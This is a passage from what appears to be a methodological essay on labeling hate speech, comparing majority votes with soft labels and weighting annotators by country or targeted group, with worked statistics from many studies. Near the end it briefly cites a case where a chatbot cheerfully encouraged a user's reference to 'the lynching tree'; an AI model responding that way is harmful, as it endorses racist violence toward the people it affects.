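Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this difficulty is general. The theorem assumes that voters are usually right and that their errors are independent, and the annotators in the example don't meet both conditions at once. Across all posts, they are usually right, but their errors are correlated. On the misleading posts alone, their errors can be independent, but they are usually wrong.

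Correlated errors can remove most of the benefit of voting. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that sort speakers at city council meetings and were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate. With independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, one point better than the best of the three, because all three used the same underlying AI model. Annotators from one country are surely less alike than these classifiers, but we can't tell from their votes how much less.

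If a contested post has a correct label, recruiting annotators from several countries can help a majority vote find it, because people with different backgrounds are less likely to share a blind spot. It doesn't help if the annotators disagree about what counts as hate.

### The majority as a summary of opinion

Even when a post has no correct label, a majority vote could serve as a small opinion poll. The formula stays the same, but p is now the share of a population that would vote "hate". If that share is 60%, a randomly chosen panel of five has a "hate" majority 68% of the time. Two such panels both choose "hate" 47% of the time and both choose "not hate" 10% of the time, so they agree about 57% of the time, only slightly more often than two coin tosses would.

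| Share of population that would vote "hate" | Five people have a "hate" majority | Two panels of three agree | Two panels of five agree | Two panels of 25 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 54% | 57% | 74% |
| 70% | 84% | 66% | 73% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 81% | 89% | over 99% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 98% | over 99% |

Someone who sees only the label "hate" can't tell which row the post belongs to. A larger panel makes the label more stable. If 60% of a population favours a label, a panel of about 65 people has a 95% chance of reaching the same majority. But the majority label still doesn't show the split.

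Unstable majorities also make a dataset inconsistent. Two nearly identical posts can receive opposite majority labels because different people judged them, even if every annotator was consistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives this as a reason to keep each annotator's labels, which tend to follow a pattern that majority voting removes.

A majority label can stay the same when the same annotators judge a post again and still depend on who they are. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) built a dataset of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, which three Saudis, three Egyptians and three Moroccans labeled as sexist or not, each in their own dialect. When the panels judged 96 comments a second time, the majority label stayed the same for 95.8% of them. But one of the Moroccans called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%, so three other Moroccans could well have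 produced different labels. Across the three dialects, about 43% of the comments with a "sexist" majority had one dissenter.

### What a written rule changes

Majority voting is much easier to defend in prescriptive annotation, because labels can be right or wrong under the written rule. Cultural differences may still lead annotators to misapply the rule, but it remains the only standard for a correct label.

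HateDay, a dataset by Tonneau and colleagues, tests this approach on 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The researchers trained 36 annotators, three per language or country, and told them to follow extensive guidelines strictly. Each trio classified its tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets and two of the three agreed on another 6.4%, leaving 0.2% without a majority.

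These figures support the written rule less strongly than they seem to, because people have nothing to disagree about in most randomly drawn tweets. The annotators disagreed on 6.6% of the tweets, more than nine times the share that was hateful, so they could have split on every hateful tweet and still reached 93.4% agreement.

*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an extreme example of the same problem. One annotator marks all of 100 posts as not hateful, and the other correctly identifies the one hateful post. They agree on 99% of the posts, but Cohen's kappa, which measures two annotators' agreement corrected for chance, is zero. Annotators do tend to disagree more about hateful posts. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), the average disagreement score was 0.50 for posts with a "hate" majority and 0.13 for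 the rest.

HateDay's training stage is better evidence that a rule, with enough training, can get annotators from different countries to agree. Each trio practised on batches of 100 posts from existing hate-speech datasets, which presumably contain far more hate than a random sample, until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. The Arabic trio, from Egypt, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates, had to meet the same threshold. In CREHate, where annotators had only a short definition, alpha within countries was between 0.34 and 0.46. Three people are a small sample, though, and stopping as soon as a trio passes makes it more likely that the passing score was partly luck.

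Even with written guidelines, annotators can agree on clear cases and split on many others. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave their annotators guidelines covering eight types of sexism and five types of comment that mention women without being sexist. On 450 hidden test comments with clear answers, the annotators were right 98.3% of the time on average, and the majority was right every time. They still split on 34.1% of all comments. That share is far higher than in HateDay, partly because the researchers deliberately included more comments that an AI model had flagged as sexist.

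*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compared crowd workers' majority labels with an expert's. The workers judged whether each German TikTok comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. The expert answered the same questions for 120 comments without seeing the workers' answers, and matched their majority on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% where the workers had been unanimous, so it must have been below 88.3% on the contested comments.

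The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.47). We'd expect this if there were a correct answer that the expert usually knew and the workers made scattered mistakes, but also if the expert held the most common opinion. The result therefore supports using the majority label but doesn't show that the label is correct.

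### Different ways to count votes

Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, compared several ways of taking a majority vote on 11,021 Turkish tweets, each labeled by three annotators. The annotators followed guidelines and could choose one or more of six categories, ranging from no hate speech to threats.

In the simple count, each category an annotator chooses counts as one vote. When the researchers merged the categories into "hate" and "no hate", an annotator who had chosen both "insult" and "threat" cast two votes for "hate", enough to tie with two colleagues who saw no hate. In the weighted count, each annotator has one vote to divide among the categories they chose.

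The researchers broke ties by taking the mildest category, the harshest one, an average or a random one. They trained a classifier on each version of the labels and tested it on two sets of tweets. The scores below are macro-F1 for "hate" against "no hate", where 100 is perfect. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed hate and false alarms and weights the two classes equally.

| Tweets and labels used for training | Score on unanimous tweets | Score when clear-majority tweets are added |
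|---|---|---|
| Unanimous tweets only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| Tweets with a clear majority, simple count | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| All tweets, ties go to the mildest category | 90.6 | 82.2 |
| All tweets, ties go to the harshest category | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| All tweets, weighted count, ties go to the harshest | 84.2 | 84.1 |
| All tweets, ties broken at random | 84.1 | 81.4 |

Training only on unanimous tweets lowers the score by ten points when the test includes tweets on which annotators disagreed, which is good evidence against discarding contested posts. The tie-breaking rule matters much less on that test, where all the other versions score within three points of each other. Choosing the mildest category helps on unanimous tweets, probably because annotators mostly agree when a tweet contains no hate.

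Every label in both tests is a unanimous or majority verdict, so the experiment measures how well a classifier reproduces those verdicts, not whether they are right. Tweets without a clear majority are in neither test, so the scores can't show which tie-breaking rule gives the best labels for them. Dehghan and colleagues did not try to model the full spread of verdicts because they believed that takes many more than three annotators per tweet.

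### Minority views and mistakes

Critics often say that majority voting silences minorities. Muhumuza and colleagues base this criticism on HateXplain, where annotators disagreed on 42.6% of the disputed test posts only over whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels on these posts, the two annotators shared at least half of their highlighted words. The researchers conclude that most of them saw the same evidence but applied different thresholds.

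That is plausible, but the highlights are weak evidence for it. Pairs of annotators who chose the same label had about as many highlighted words in common as pairs who chose different labels, and someone who misses a joke could highlight the same words as someone who gets it.

Some minority votes are certainly mistakes. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, took 100 disputed posts from each of two datasets on sexism and had an expert decide whether each disagreement was a valid difference of opinion or noise. The expert judged 69% valid in one dataset and 76% in the other. By this measure, majority voting discards two or three defensible views for every mistake it corrects. The true ratio may be lower, because a vote counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it, and a sympathetic reader can do that for most votes.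 Also, many of the valid disagreements in the second dataset were about which type of sexism a post contained, when more than one type fitted.

A different method, using the repeated comments in the Arabic dataset, gives a similar result. Annotators who labeled a comment twice chose the same label 93.4% of the time. If the changes were random slips, each judgment had about a 3.4% chance of being one, and three people who really agreed would appear to split on about 10% of comments. The annotators actually split on 34.1%, so slips explain less than a third of the splits. This estimate is rough because only 96 comments were repeated and annotators may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

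An annotator who casts a minority vote may not belong to a minority group. Pandya and colleagues state that their results concern votes, not the identities of the voters. The outvoted annotator can also be the less sensitive reader. In the Arabic dataset, the lone dissenter chose "not sexist" on 18.1% of comments and "sexist" on 16.1%.

A majority that repeatedly outvotes the same group on the same kind of post would be better evidence of silencing, because careless mistakes wouldn't follow that pattern. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that uses such patterns to separate real disagreement between groups from careless or spam answers. In simulations where the minority had a quarter as much data as the majority, the method recovered most of the minority's true labels, although less accurately than the majority's. Its accuracy for the minority fell by a further 4.2% on average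 when the share of spam rose from zero to 25%. Methods like this need the individual votes, so they don't work on datasets that contain only the majority labels.

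## What a soft label says about a contested post

A soft label keeps the dissenting votes that a majority label drops, but people easily read more into the number than it contains. Suppose two of five annotators call a post hate. The soft label is 0.4, which could mean any of the following:

- 40% of this panel called the post hate.
- About 40% of some larger population would call it hate.
- There is a 40% chance that the post is hateful.

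We can tell only what share of the five annotators chose each label from the votes alone. That share would be accurate even if the annotators were all friends, or if one of them hadn't read the post.

A soft label estimates the share of a population that would call a post hate only if the annotators resemble a random sample of that population. Suppose half of a population are strict readers, 60% of whom would call the post hate, and half are lenient readers, 20% of whom would, so the population share is 40%. A panel of four strict readers and one lenient reader would give 52% on average, and a larger panel with the same mix would be just as far off. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) simulates a population much like this one and corrects unbalanced annotator pools by repeating some annotations until the mix matches the population. This requires knowing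 each annotator's type.

The third reading assumes that the post has a correct label, and even then the probability is usually not 40%. Suppose "hate" and "not hate" are equally likely beforehand and each annotator is independently right 70% of the time. Two "hate" votes and three "not hate" votes then have these probabilities, leaving out a factor common to both:

- if the post is hate: 0.7² × 0.3³ = 0.013
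- if it is not: 0.3² × 0.7³ = 0.031

The chance that the post is hate is therefore 0.013/(0.013 + 0.031), or 30%. It would be 10% if the annotators were right 90% of the time, and 40% only if they were right exactly 60% of the time. The chance also depends on panel size. Ten "hate" votes out of 25 also give a soft label of 0.4, but with annotators who are right 70% of the time, the chance that the post is hate is only 1.4%.

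This reading makes sense for some tasks. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), about six people labeled each handwritten digit. They were unanimous on only 60% of the images, yet each image has a correct label, the digit the writer meant to write. Without a written rule, a contested post has no such label. Statistical methods for recovering a true label don't provide one, because they assume that it exists. The method in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), for example, also requires annotators to be right more often than wrong.

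Classifier outputs are ambiguous in the same way. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers sometimes treat a classifier's output as the probability that its prediction is correct, and sometimes as the share of people who would choose each label. An output of 0.5 could mean that people would split evenly or that the prediction is unreliable.

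### Sampling error

Even with a random panel, a soft label only estimates the share of the population that would vote "hate". If that share is q, the standard error of a soft label from n annotators is √(q(1 − q)/n).

| Annotators | Possible soft labels | Standard error if q is 50% | Standard error if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 26 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
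| 100 | 101 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If two of five annotators vote "hate", the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of the population who would vote the same way is 5% to 85%. If ten of 25 do, the interval narrows to between 21% and 61%.

Small panels also make contested posts look settled. If a population is evenly divided on whether a post is hate, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree a quarter of the time. If 10% of a population would call a post hate, five annotators will all vote "not hate" 59% of the time, giving a soft label of 0.

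HateWiC, a dataset of potentially hateful terms in example sentences, typically has three annotators per sentence. *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification* (Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2025) sorts its 3,845 sentences by whether all (971), most (844), few (761) or none (1,269) of the annotators found the term hateful. These four words fairly describe what three votes can show, but writing "most" as 0.67 suggests a precision that the data don't have.

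### How many annotators are enough

The number of annotators a soft label needs depends on what the label is for. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* with 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli trained classifiers on soft labels computed from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of these judgments and scored them on two measures, using pairs they had not seen.

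The first measure was KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the human ones. The second was entropy correlation, which measures whether the classifier is most uncertain about the pairs on which people disagree most. The table shows how much of the improvement from majority labels to full soft labels each panel size achieved. Kohli repeated the experiment on 990 conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. The full panel for these was 58 people.

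| Annotators | Sentence pairs, KL divergence | Sentence pairs, entropy correlation | Safety ratings, KL divergence | Safety ratings, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

KL divergence levels off at about 10 annotators for the sentence pairs, while entropy correlation levels off at 20 to 50. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few annotators can estimate fairly well. Finding the items that divide annotators also requires good estimates of the smaller shares.

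Despite these results, ten annotators may be too few to describe opinion on one post. A classifier learns from thousands of labels, so some of their random errors cancel out, but a single soft label from ten people can have a standard error of 0.16. Kohli also compared the labels directly and found that the amount of disagreement among three annotators had a correlation of only 0.44 with the amount among all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 for ten annotators and 0.85 for 20.

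Kohli expects the general pattern to hold elsewhere, but not necessarily the exact numbers. The experiments used a fixed set of posts, so they don't show whether a project with a budget for 10,000 votes should collect ten on each of 1,000 posts or five on each of 2,000.

### What a split vote mixes together

Suppose a post contains a slur that some members of the targeted group use among themselves. Five annotators vote as follows:

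| Annotator | Vote | Reason | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hate | Objects to the word, whoever uses it | Values |
| 2 | hate | Assumes that the writer is an outsider | Missing context |
| 3 | not hate | Takes an unclear sentence as a joke | Ambiguous wording |
| 4 | not hate | Doesn't know that the word is a slur | Misunderstanding |
| 5 | not hate | Clicked without reading | Carelessness |

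The soft label is 0.4, and it would also be 0.4 if all five annotators had understood the post perfectly and disagreed about the word. Annotator 2 might choose a different label after learning who wrote the post. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that nobody can judge a reclaimed slur without knowing who wrote it. Annotator 4 might choose a different label after reading a dictionary entry.

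*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) divides the causes of disagreement into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. According to Xu and Jurgens, the paper found that subjectivity was the main cause in offensive-language data. Ambiguity was the main cause in the coding of CREHate described earlier, which used the same categories, so the ranking may depend on the posts and on who codes them.

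The soft label also doesn't show whether the annotators were sure. Two people could be certain that a post is hate and three certain that it isn't, or all five could find it borderline. Disagreement between people who are certain may be more common. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judging sentence pairs could choose several labels if they were undecided, but 83% of their responses contained only one. Most of the variation was between people with clear opinions, though this might not hold for hate speech.

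Careless annotators who answer at random pull soft labels towards 0.5, and a larger panel doesn't reduce this effect. If 10% of annotators choose at random, a post that nobody else considers hateful gets an average soft label of 0.05, and one that everyone else considers hateful gets 0.95. A majority vote among 25 people would almost always remove the error in both cases, so majority labels have an advantage when the attentive annotators agree.

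### Separating mistakes from differences of opinion

Dataset makers can catch people like annotator 5 with attention checks whose right answers nobody could reasonably dispute. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) recommends filtering annotators by whether they are consistent with themselves rather than whether they agree with others.

Having the same annotator label a post twice measures that consistency. In the Arabic sexism dataset described earlier, repeat labels suggested that random slips explained less than a third of the split votes. But repeat labeling misses many misunderstandings, especially those that come from unfamiliarity with another country's usage. Annotator 4, who doesn't know the slur, would probably give the same answer both times.

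A more direct test is to give annotators the missing information. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that annotators judge posts differently when told the writer's probable race or dialect. If annotators stop disagreeing once they know who wrote the post, missing context probably caused the split.

Asking narrower questions can also increase agreement. In a pilot with 24 annotators for *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group decided whether comments were hate speech under the definition in Malta's criminal code. Another answered a series of questions, such as whether the comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a threat, and the researchers worked out a hate label from the answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. Some of that improvement must come from the researchers deciding which combinations of answers count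 as hate, which the first group had to decide for themselves.

Written reasons give the most information. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators explain each label they gave to a pair of sentences, then judge in a second round whether their own and other people's explanations made sense. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it rejects their own explanation, and as a plausible alternative if they stand by it, even if nobody else chose that label. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second for 500 items, or roughly five minutes per item. *EVADE* (2025) uses explanations written by a language model to look for errors, which should cost much less.

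In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators wrote down the main toxic implication they saw in a Reddit comment and then answered questions about it, including what kind of claim the comment made, for instance about a group's behaviour or its nature. They later went back over 47 English comments to find out why their answers differed.

| Outcome for that question | Share of comments |
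|---|---|
| Same answer from everyone | 38% |
| Someone had made an error | 11% |
| Different answers, all correct | 23% |
| Different perspectives | 15% |
| Unresolved, alone or with other causes | 13% |

In more than a third of the cases where annotators gave different answers, every answer was correct because the annotators had picked out different implications of the same comment. But the researchers chose only comments that everyone had already agreed were toxic or not toxic. Their figures therefore don't show how many disagreements are errors when annotators disagree about whether a comment is toxic, which is the kind of disagreement a hate label records.

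Without written reasons, researchers have to rely on patterns in the votes. *NUTMEG*, the statistical method mentioned earlier, treats each vote as either the true label of the annotator's group or spam. In simulations, its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a 0.81 correlation with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one true label for everybody. But if the groups are countries, a Singaporean who sincerely disagrees with most Singaporeans looks like a spammer. Since people within a country often disagree, the method could remove many of the views that a soft label is supposed to keep.

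### Graded scales

Annotators can also rate how hateful a post is, which shows the strength of their views as well as the direction. The usual summary is the average, and it can hide two opposed camps. Suppose ten people rate two posts from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (extremely hateful):

| Post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.7 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.7 |

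Most people find post A mildly hateful, while post B divides them sharply. Converting the ratings to yes-or-no votes doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the cut-off. If a rating of 4 or more counts as "hate", the soft labels are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. If a rating of 3 is enough, the labels are 0.6 and 0.4, and A ranks as more hateful. When annotators vote yes or no directly, each privately chooses their own cut-off.

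The remedy is to keep the share of annotators who chose each rating. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) uses a measure called nDFU to detect opposed camps in these shares. It starts at the most common rating and moves outwards in both directions, looking for rises in the share from one rating to the next. If opinion has a single peak, there are none. The score is the largest rise divided by the share of the most common rating. Post A has no rise, so it scores 0. For post B, the share rises from 0 to 0.4 at the top of the scale and the most common rating has a share of 0.5, so the score is 0.8.

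Researchers need to calculate this measure separately for each post, because combining posts can hide splits that run in opposite directions, as averaging did in the ten-post example. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found that the measure is undefined for two annotators and of little use for three. They estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough to reliably link a division to a group such as women or men.

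Scales have a drawback too, since the D3CODE results suggested that some people choose high numbers for everything. Pavlovic and colleagues preferred "yes", "no" and "unsure" for their digits, citing research in which yes-or-no questions got more consistent answers than rating scales. These three options are probably better for a hate-speech dataset with only three or five annotators per post, because most points on a five-point scale would get no votes.

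### Prejudice counted as perspective

Some researchers who favour soft labels regard every vote as legitimate. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a study of personalised moderation, treats each hate-speech annotation as a valid expression of someone's perspective rather than an error. Critics can reply that this gives a racist's vote the same standing as anyone else's. An annotator who shares a post's hostility towards a group has an obvious reason to call it harmless. If two of five annotators do so, the soft label falls from 1.0 to 0.6, and a classifier trained on it learns that the post is less clearly hateful.

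Disagreement can contain useful information. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that offensive-language examples with low agreement are not simply random and still help to train classifiers. This is good evidence against the claim that dissenting votes are mostly careless, but it doesn't rule out that they reflect prejudice, since prejudice isn't random either.

Majority voting counts prejudiced votes too. If three of five annotators are prejudiced and vote "not hate", that becomes the majority label, which leaves out the other two annotators' votes for "hate". A soft label of 0.4 preserves that disagreement. The majority label does better when prejudiced annotators are a minority, because their votes then don't affect it.

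Removing annotators whose votes are far from the average is also risky. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish statistical bias (distance from the average) from social bias (prejudice against a group). An annotator from the targeted community may be far from the average because they recognise an insult that the others miss, in which case the average is the prejudiced judgment.

These replies justify keeping the votes, but not treating all of them as equally good judgments. Fleisig and colleagues argue that dataset makers should state which disagreements they accept. One person may reasonably label a picture of a bird "bird" and another "painting", but neither could reasonably label it "cat". For hate speech, the makers might decide that someone who doesn't recognise a slur shouldn't judge posts containing it, or that they won't accept a belief in one group's inferiority as a reason for a label.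 Either rule makes the dataset less a survey of opinion and more an application of a chosen standard. If the makers publish the rule and the individual votes, anyone who disagrees with the rule can recalculate the labels.

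## How the mix of countries changes both kinds of label

When annotators come from several countries, the label also depends on how the dataset's makers combine the countries. Different methods can give different labels even if nobody changes their vote. The main options are:

- a pooled majority label, where every annotator has one vote
- a majority of country majorities, where each country's annotators choose a verdict and each country then has one vote
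- a pooled soft label
- a weighted soft label, which averages the countries' soft labels using weights that the makers choose
- a separate soft label for each country

Suppose five annotators in each of five countries judge three posts. The column headings give the number of "hate" votes in each country, from A to E.

| Label | 3-3-3-0-0 | 2-2-2-2-2 | 5-5-0-0-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | not hate | not hate | not hate |
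| Majority of country majorities | hate | not hate | not hate |
| Pooled soft label | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weighted soft label (A counts for 60%, the others for 10% each) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Soft label per country | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.4 in all five | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Only 9 of the 25 annotators call the 3-3-3-0-0 post hate, so its pooled majority label is "not hate". But if each country has one vote, the label is "hate", because three of the five countries have a narrow "hate" majority. A three-to-two vote in one country then counts as much as a unanimous vote in another. The opposite can also happen. With "hate" votes of 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, 16 of the 25 annotators vote "hate", but three of the five countries have a "not hate" majority.

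The "hate" label for the 3-3-3-0-0 post is also fragile. If any one of the nine "hate" voters changed their vote, only two of the five countries would have a "hate" majority and the label would flip.

One reason to count countries instead of people is to stop the country with the most annotators from deciding every label. A soft label with equal country weights also does that, and it reflects how large each country's majority is. Counting countries makes more sense if they act as units, for example if a platform's national offices each have one vote on a shared rule.

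An even number of countries or regions can also tie. Davani and colleagues list three comments from D3CODE that four regional majorities found offensive and four did not. One was about transgender athletes and students, one was about Americans' support for abortion and same-sex marriage, and one mocked Trump supporters for defending a man it called a child predator. The Latin American majority found all three offensive, and the Western European and Sinosphere majorities found none offensive. The other five regions changed sides from comment to comment, so knowing which regions are strict would not be enough to predict these labels. These are among the most divisive comments in the dataset, though, and a regional majority may be only two people out of three.

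### Disagreement within and between countries

The 2-2-2-2-2 and 5-5-0-0-0 posts have the same pooled labels, both majority and soft, but every country is divided on one post and no country is divided on the other. A standard formula separates these two kinds of disagreement. If p is the share of all annotators who voted "hate", and p_c is the share in country c, then with equal panels

p(1 − p) = mean of p_c(1 − p_c) + mean of (p_c − p)².

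The left side is the variance of the votes, counting "hate" as 1 and "not hate" as 0. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.25 if they split evenly. The first term on the right is the average disagreement within each country, and the second is the disagreement between countries. If the panels differ in size, each country counts in proportion to its number of annotators. The table includes the invented post from the first section, which had votes of 5, 3, 3, 1 and 0.

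| Post | Total variance | Within countries | Between countries | Share between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2-2 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 | 0% |
| 3-3-3-0-0 | 0.230 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 38% |
| 5-3-3-1-0 | 0.250 | 0.128 | 0.122 | 49% |
| 5-5-0-0-0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 | 100% |

Someone who has only the pooled soft label can calculate the total variance, but not how it divides into the two parts.

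With five votes per country, some of the variance between countries is due to chance. If the 25 votes were assigned to countries at random, one-sixth of the variance would still fall between countries on average. A split at least as uneven as 3-3-3-0-0 would occur about 7% of the time, so the post with that split is only weak evidence that the countries differ. A 5-5-0-0-0 split, with any two countries unanimous for "hate", would occur about once in 330,000 random assignments.

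The same formula works for other groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully encouraged them. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, which gives a pooled soft label of 0.59. But 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

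### How recruitment changes the label

Suppose 80% of people in one country and 20% in another would call a post hate. If 80% of the annotators come from the stricter country, the expected pooled soft label is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If 80% come from the more lenient country, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The majority label will usually change from "hate" to "not hate", even though opinion within each country has not changed.

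The choice of country can affect a whole dataset as well as single posts. For the memes that Bui and colleagues used, a project that recruited only in China would have reported a rate of hate 12 percentage points higher than one that recruited only in the United States.

A pooled label is in effect a weighted label whose weights are the numbers of people recruited. Survey researchers correct for an unbalanced sample by giving each group its proper share of the total, a method called poststratification. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* applies it to annotation. Each annotator's weight is

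w = their group's share of the target population / its share of the annotators.

If the two countries should count equally but supply 80% and 20% of the annotators, each annotator's weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in the first country and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in the second. The expected soft label is then 0.5, and would still be 0.5 if the two shares were swapped.

PAIR applies the weights by copying annotations. In the paper's simulation, annotators who were less likely to see hate made up two-thirds of the panel but half of the population. Their weight was 0.75 and the others' was 1.5, so the researchers counted each of the others' labels twice. For offensive language, classifiers trained on the unbalanced labels predicted shares that were further from the population's than those trained on balanced labels did. The two sets of classifiers were about equally accurate, so a researcher who checks only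 accuracy could easily miss the problem.

Counting a vote more than once adds no information, so a weighted soft label is less precise than one from the same number of annotators recruited evenly. With 80 annotators from one country and 20 from the other, weighting the countries equally gives a soft label only as precise as one from 64 evenly recruited annotators. If nobody from a country took part, weighting cannot show what people there think.

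Weights also don't carry over from one dataset to another. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) notes that a survey weight is not an attribute of a person. A Singaporean annotator's weight depends on how many other Singaporeans took part, and it can differ from post to post if the panel of annotators changes.

### Choosing the weights

Calculating weights is easy once someone has chosen a target population, but choosing one means judging whose opinion should count. The CREHate post with a slur for Aboriginal people had a "hate" majority everywhere except Singapore and the United States, so its label can depend on how much weight those two countries get.

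If each country's verdict counts equally, the label is "hate", by three countries to two. Equal weights treat each country as a community whose norms deserve the same respect, whatever its size. But they also give Singapore more than 50 times as much influence per resident as the United States.

Weighting each country's verdict by its population gives people equal influence instead. About two-thirds of the people in these five countries are American, so the label becomes "not hate". In Multi3Hate, China and India would have more than four-fifths of the weight. Small countries would have almost no influence, even on posts about their own minorities.

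A platform might prefer to weight countries by how many of their users a post affects. If the post with the slur appeared on an Australian forum, most readers would be Australian and the label would probably be "hate". These weights suit a label meant to predict how readers will react. But they change with the audience, which outsiders usually can't measure, and they leave out people who have stopped using the platform because of abuse.

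### Giving more weight to the targeted group

The dataset's makers could also give more weight to labels from the people a post is about. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms it, because it would affect them most and they probably have the most relevant experience.

A group may have very few members among the annotators. If it makes up 10% of the annotator pool, a random panel of five includes none of its members 59% of the time. Its members form a majority less than 1% of the time, so the other annotators can nearly always outvote them.

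Fleisig and colleagues tried to make up for this by predicting the missing opinions. They used a dataset in which five Americans rated the offensiveness of each comment on a five-point scale. Their system identifies the group that a comment targets and predicts how members of that group would rate it, based on annotators' demographic details and their answers to a survey about online content. Its average error in predicting the group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a system that ignored differences between annotators.

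That improvement helps find posts on which the targeted group may disagree with the majority, but the predictions are a poor replacement for real votes. In a check of 100 comments, the system identified exactly the right groups for only 58. The researchers say that such predictions are no substitute for recruiting enough members of minority groups, and they warn against treating a group as if all its members agreed.

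Giving the targeted group more weight doesn't always produce more "hate" labels. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts, three from members of the targeted group and three from other Americans. The two groups' labels differed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. Outsiders tended to see harm that members did not in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but to miss harm that members saw in posts about Asian people.

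Some of these differences must be due to chance, because there were only three ratings on each side. The annotators also judged whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so the outsiders were guessing at other people's reactions. But *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) also provides evidence, like *ModelCitizens*, that members aren't always stricter. It found only a mild tendency for annotators to see more hate against their own group than outsiders do, and not in every group.

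The labels also depend on which outsiders take part. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) notes that people with negative beliefs about a group are less likely to label speech against it as hateful. Its classifier therefore accounts for the combination of the annotator's group and the targeted group, instead of treating each annotator group as equally strict about every target.

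Country weights can't serve the same purpose. One of the posts that Lee and colleagues collected from Singaporean sources calls Malays' "holier than thou" attitude sickening. The Australian and British majorities labeled it hate, but the Singaporean majority did not. Giving Singapore more weight because the post is about Singapore would make a "hate" label less likely. Malays are a minority in Singapore, and CREHate doesn't show how any Malay annotators voted.

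In some countries, asking annotators which groups they belong to could also endanger them. Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a persecuted group may not be able to identify themselves safely.

### Estimating a country's opinion from a few votes

Dataset makers can leave the choice of weights to users by publishing a separate soft label for each country. But each of these labels comes from very few votes. To reduce the standard error on an evenly divided post from 0.22 to 0.10 in every country, Lee and colleagues would have needed 125 votes per post instead of 25, or 197,500 in total instead of 39,500.

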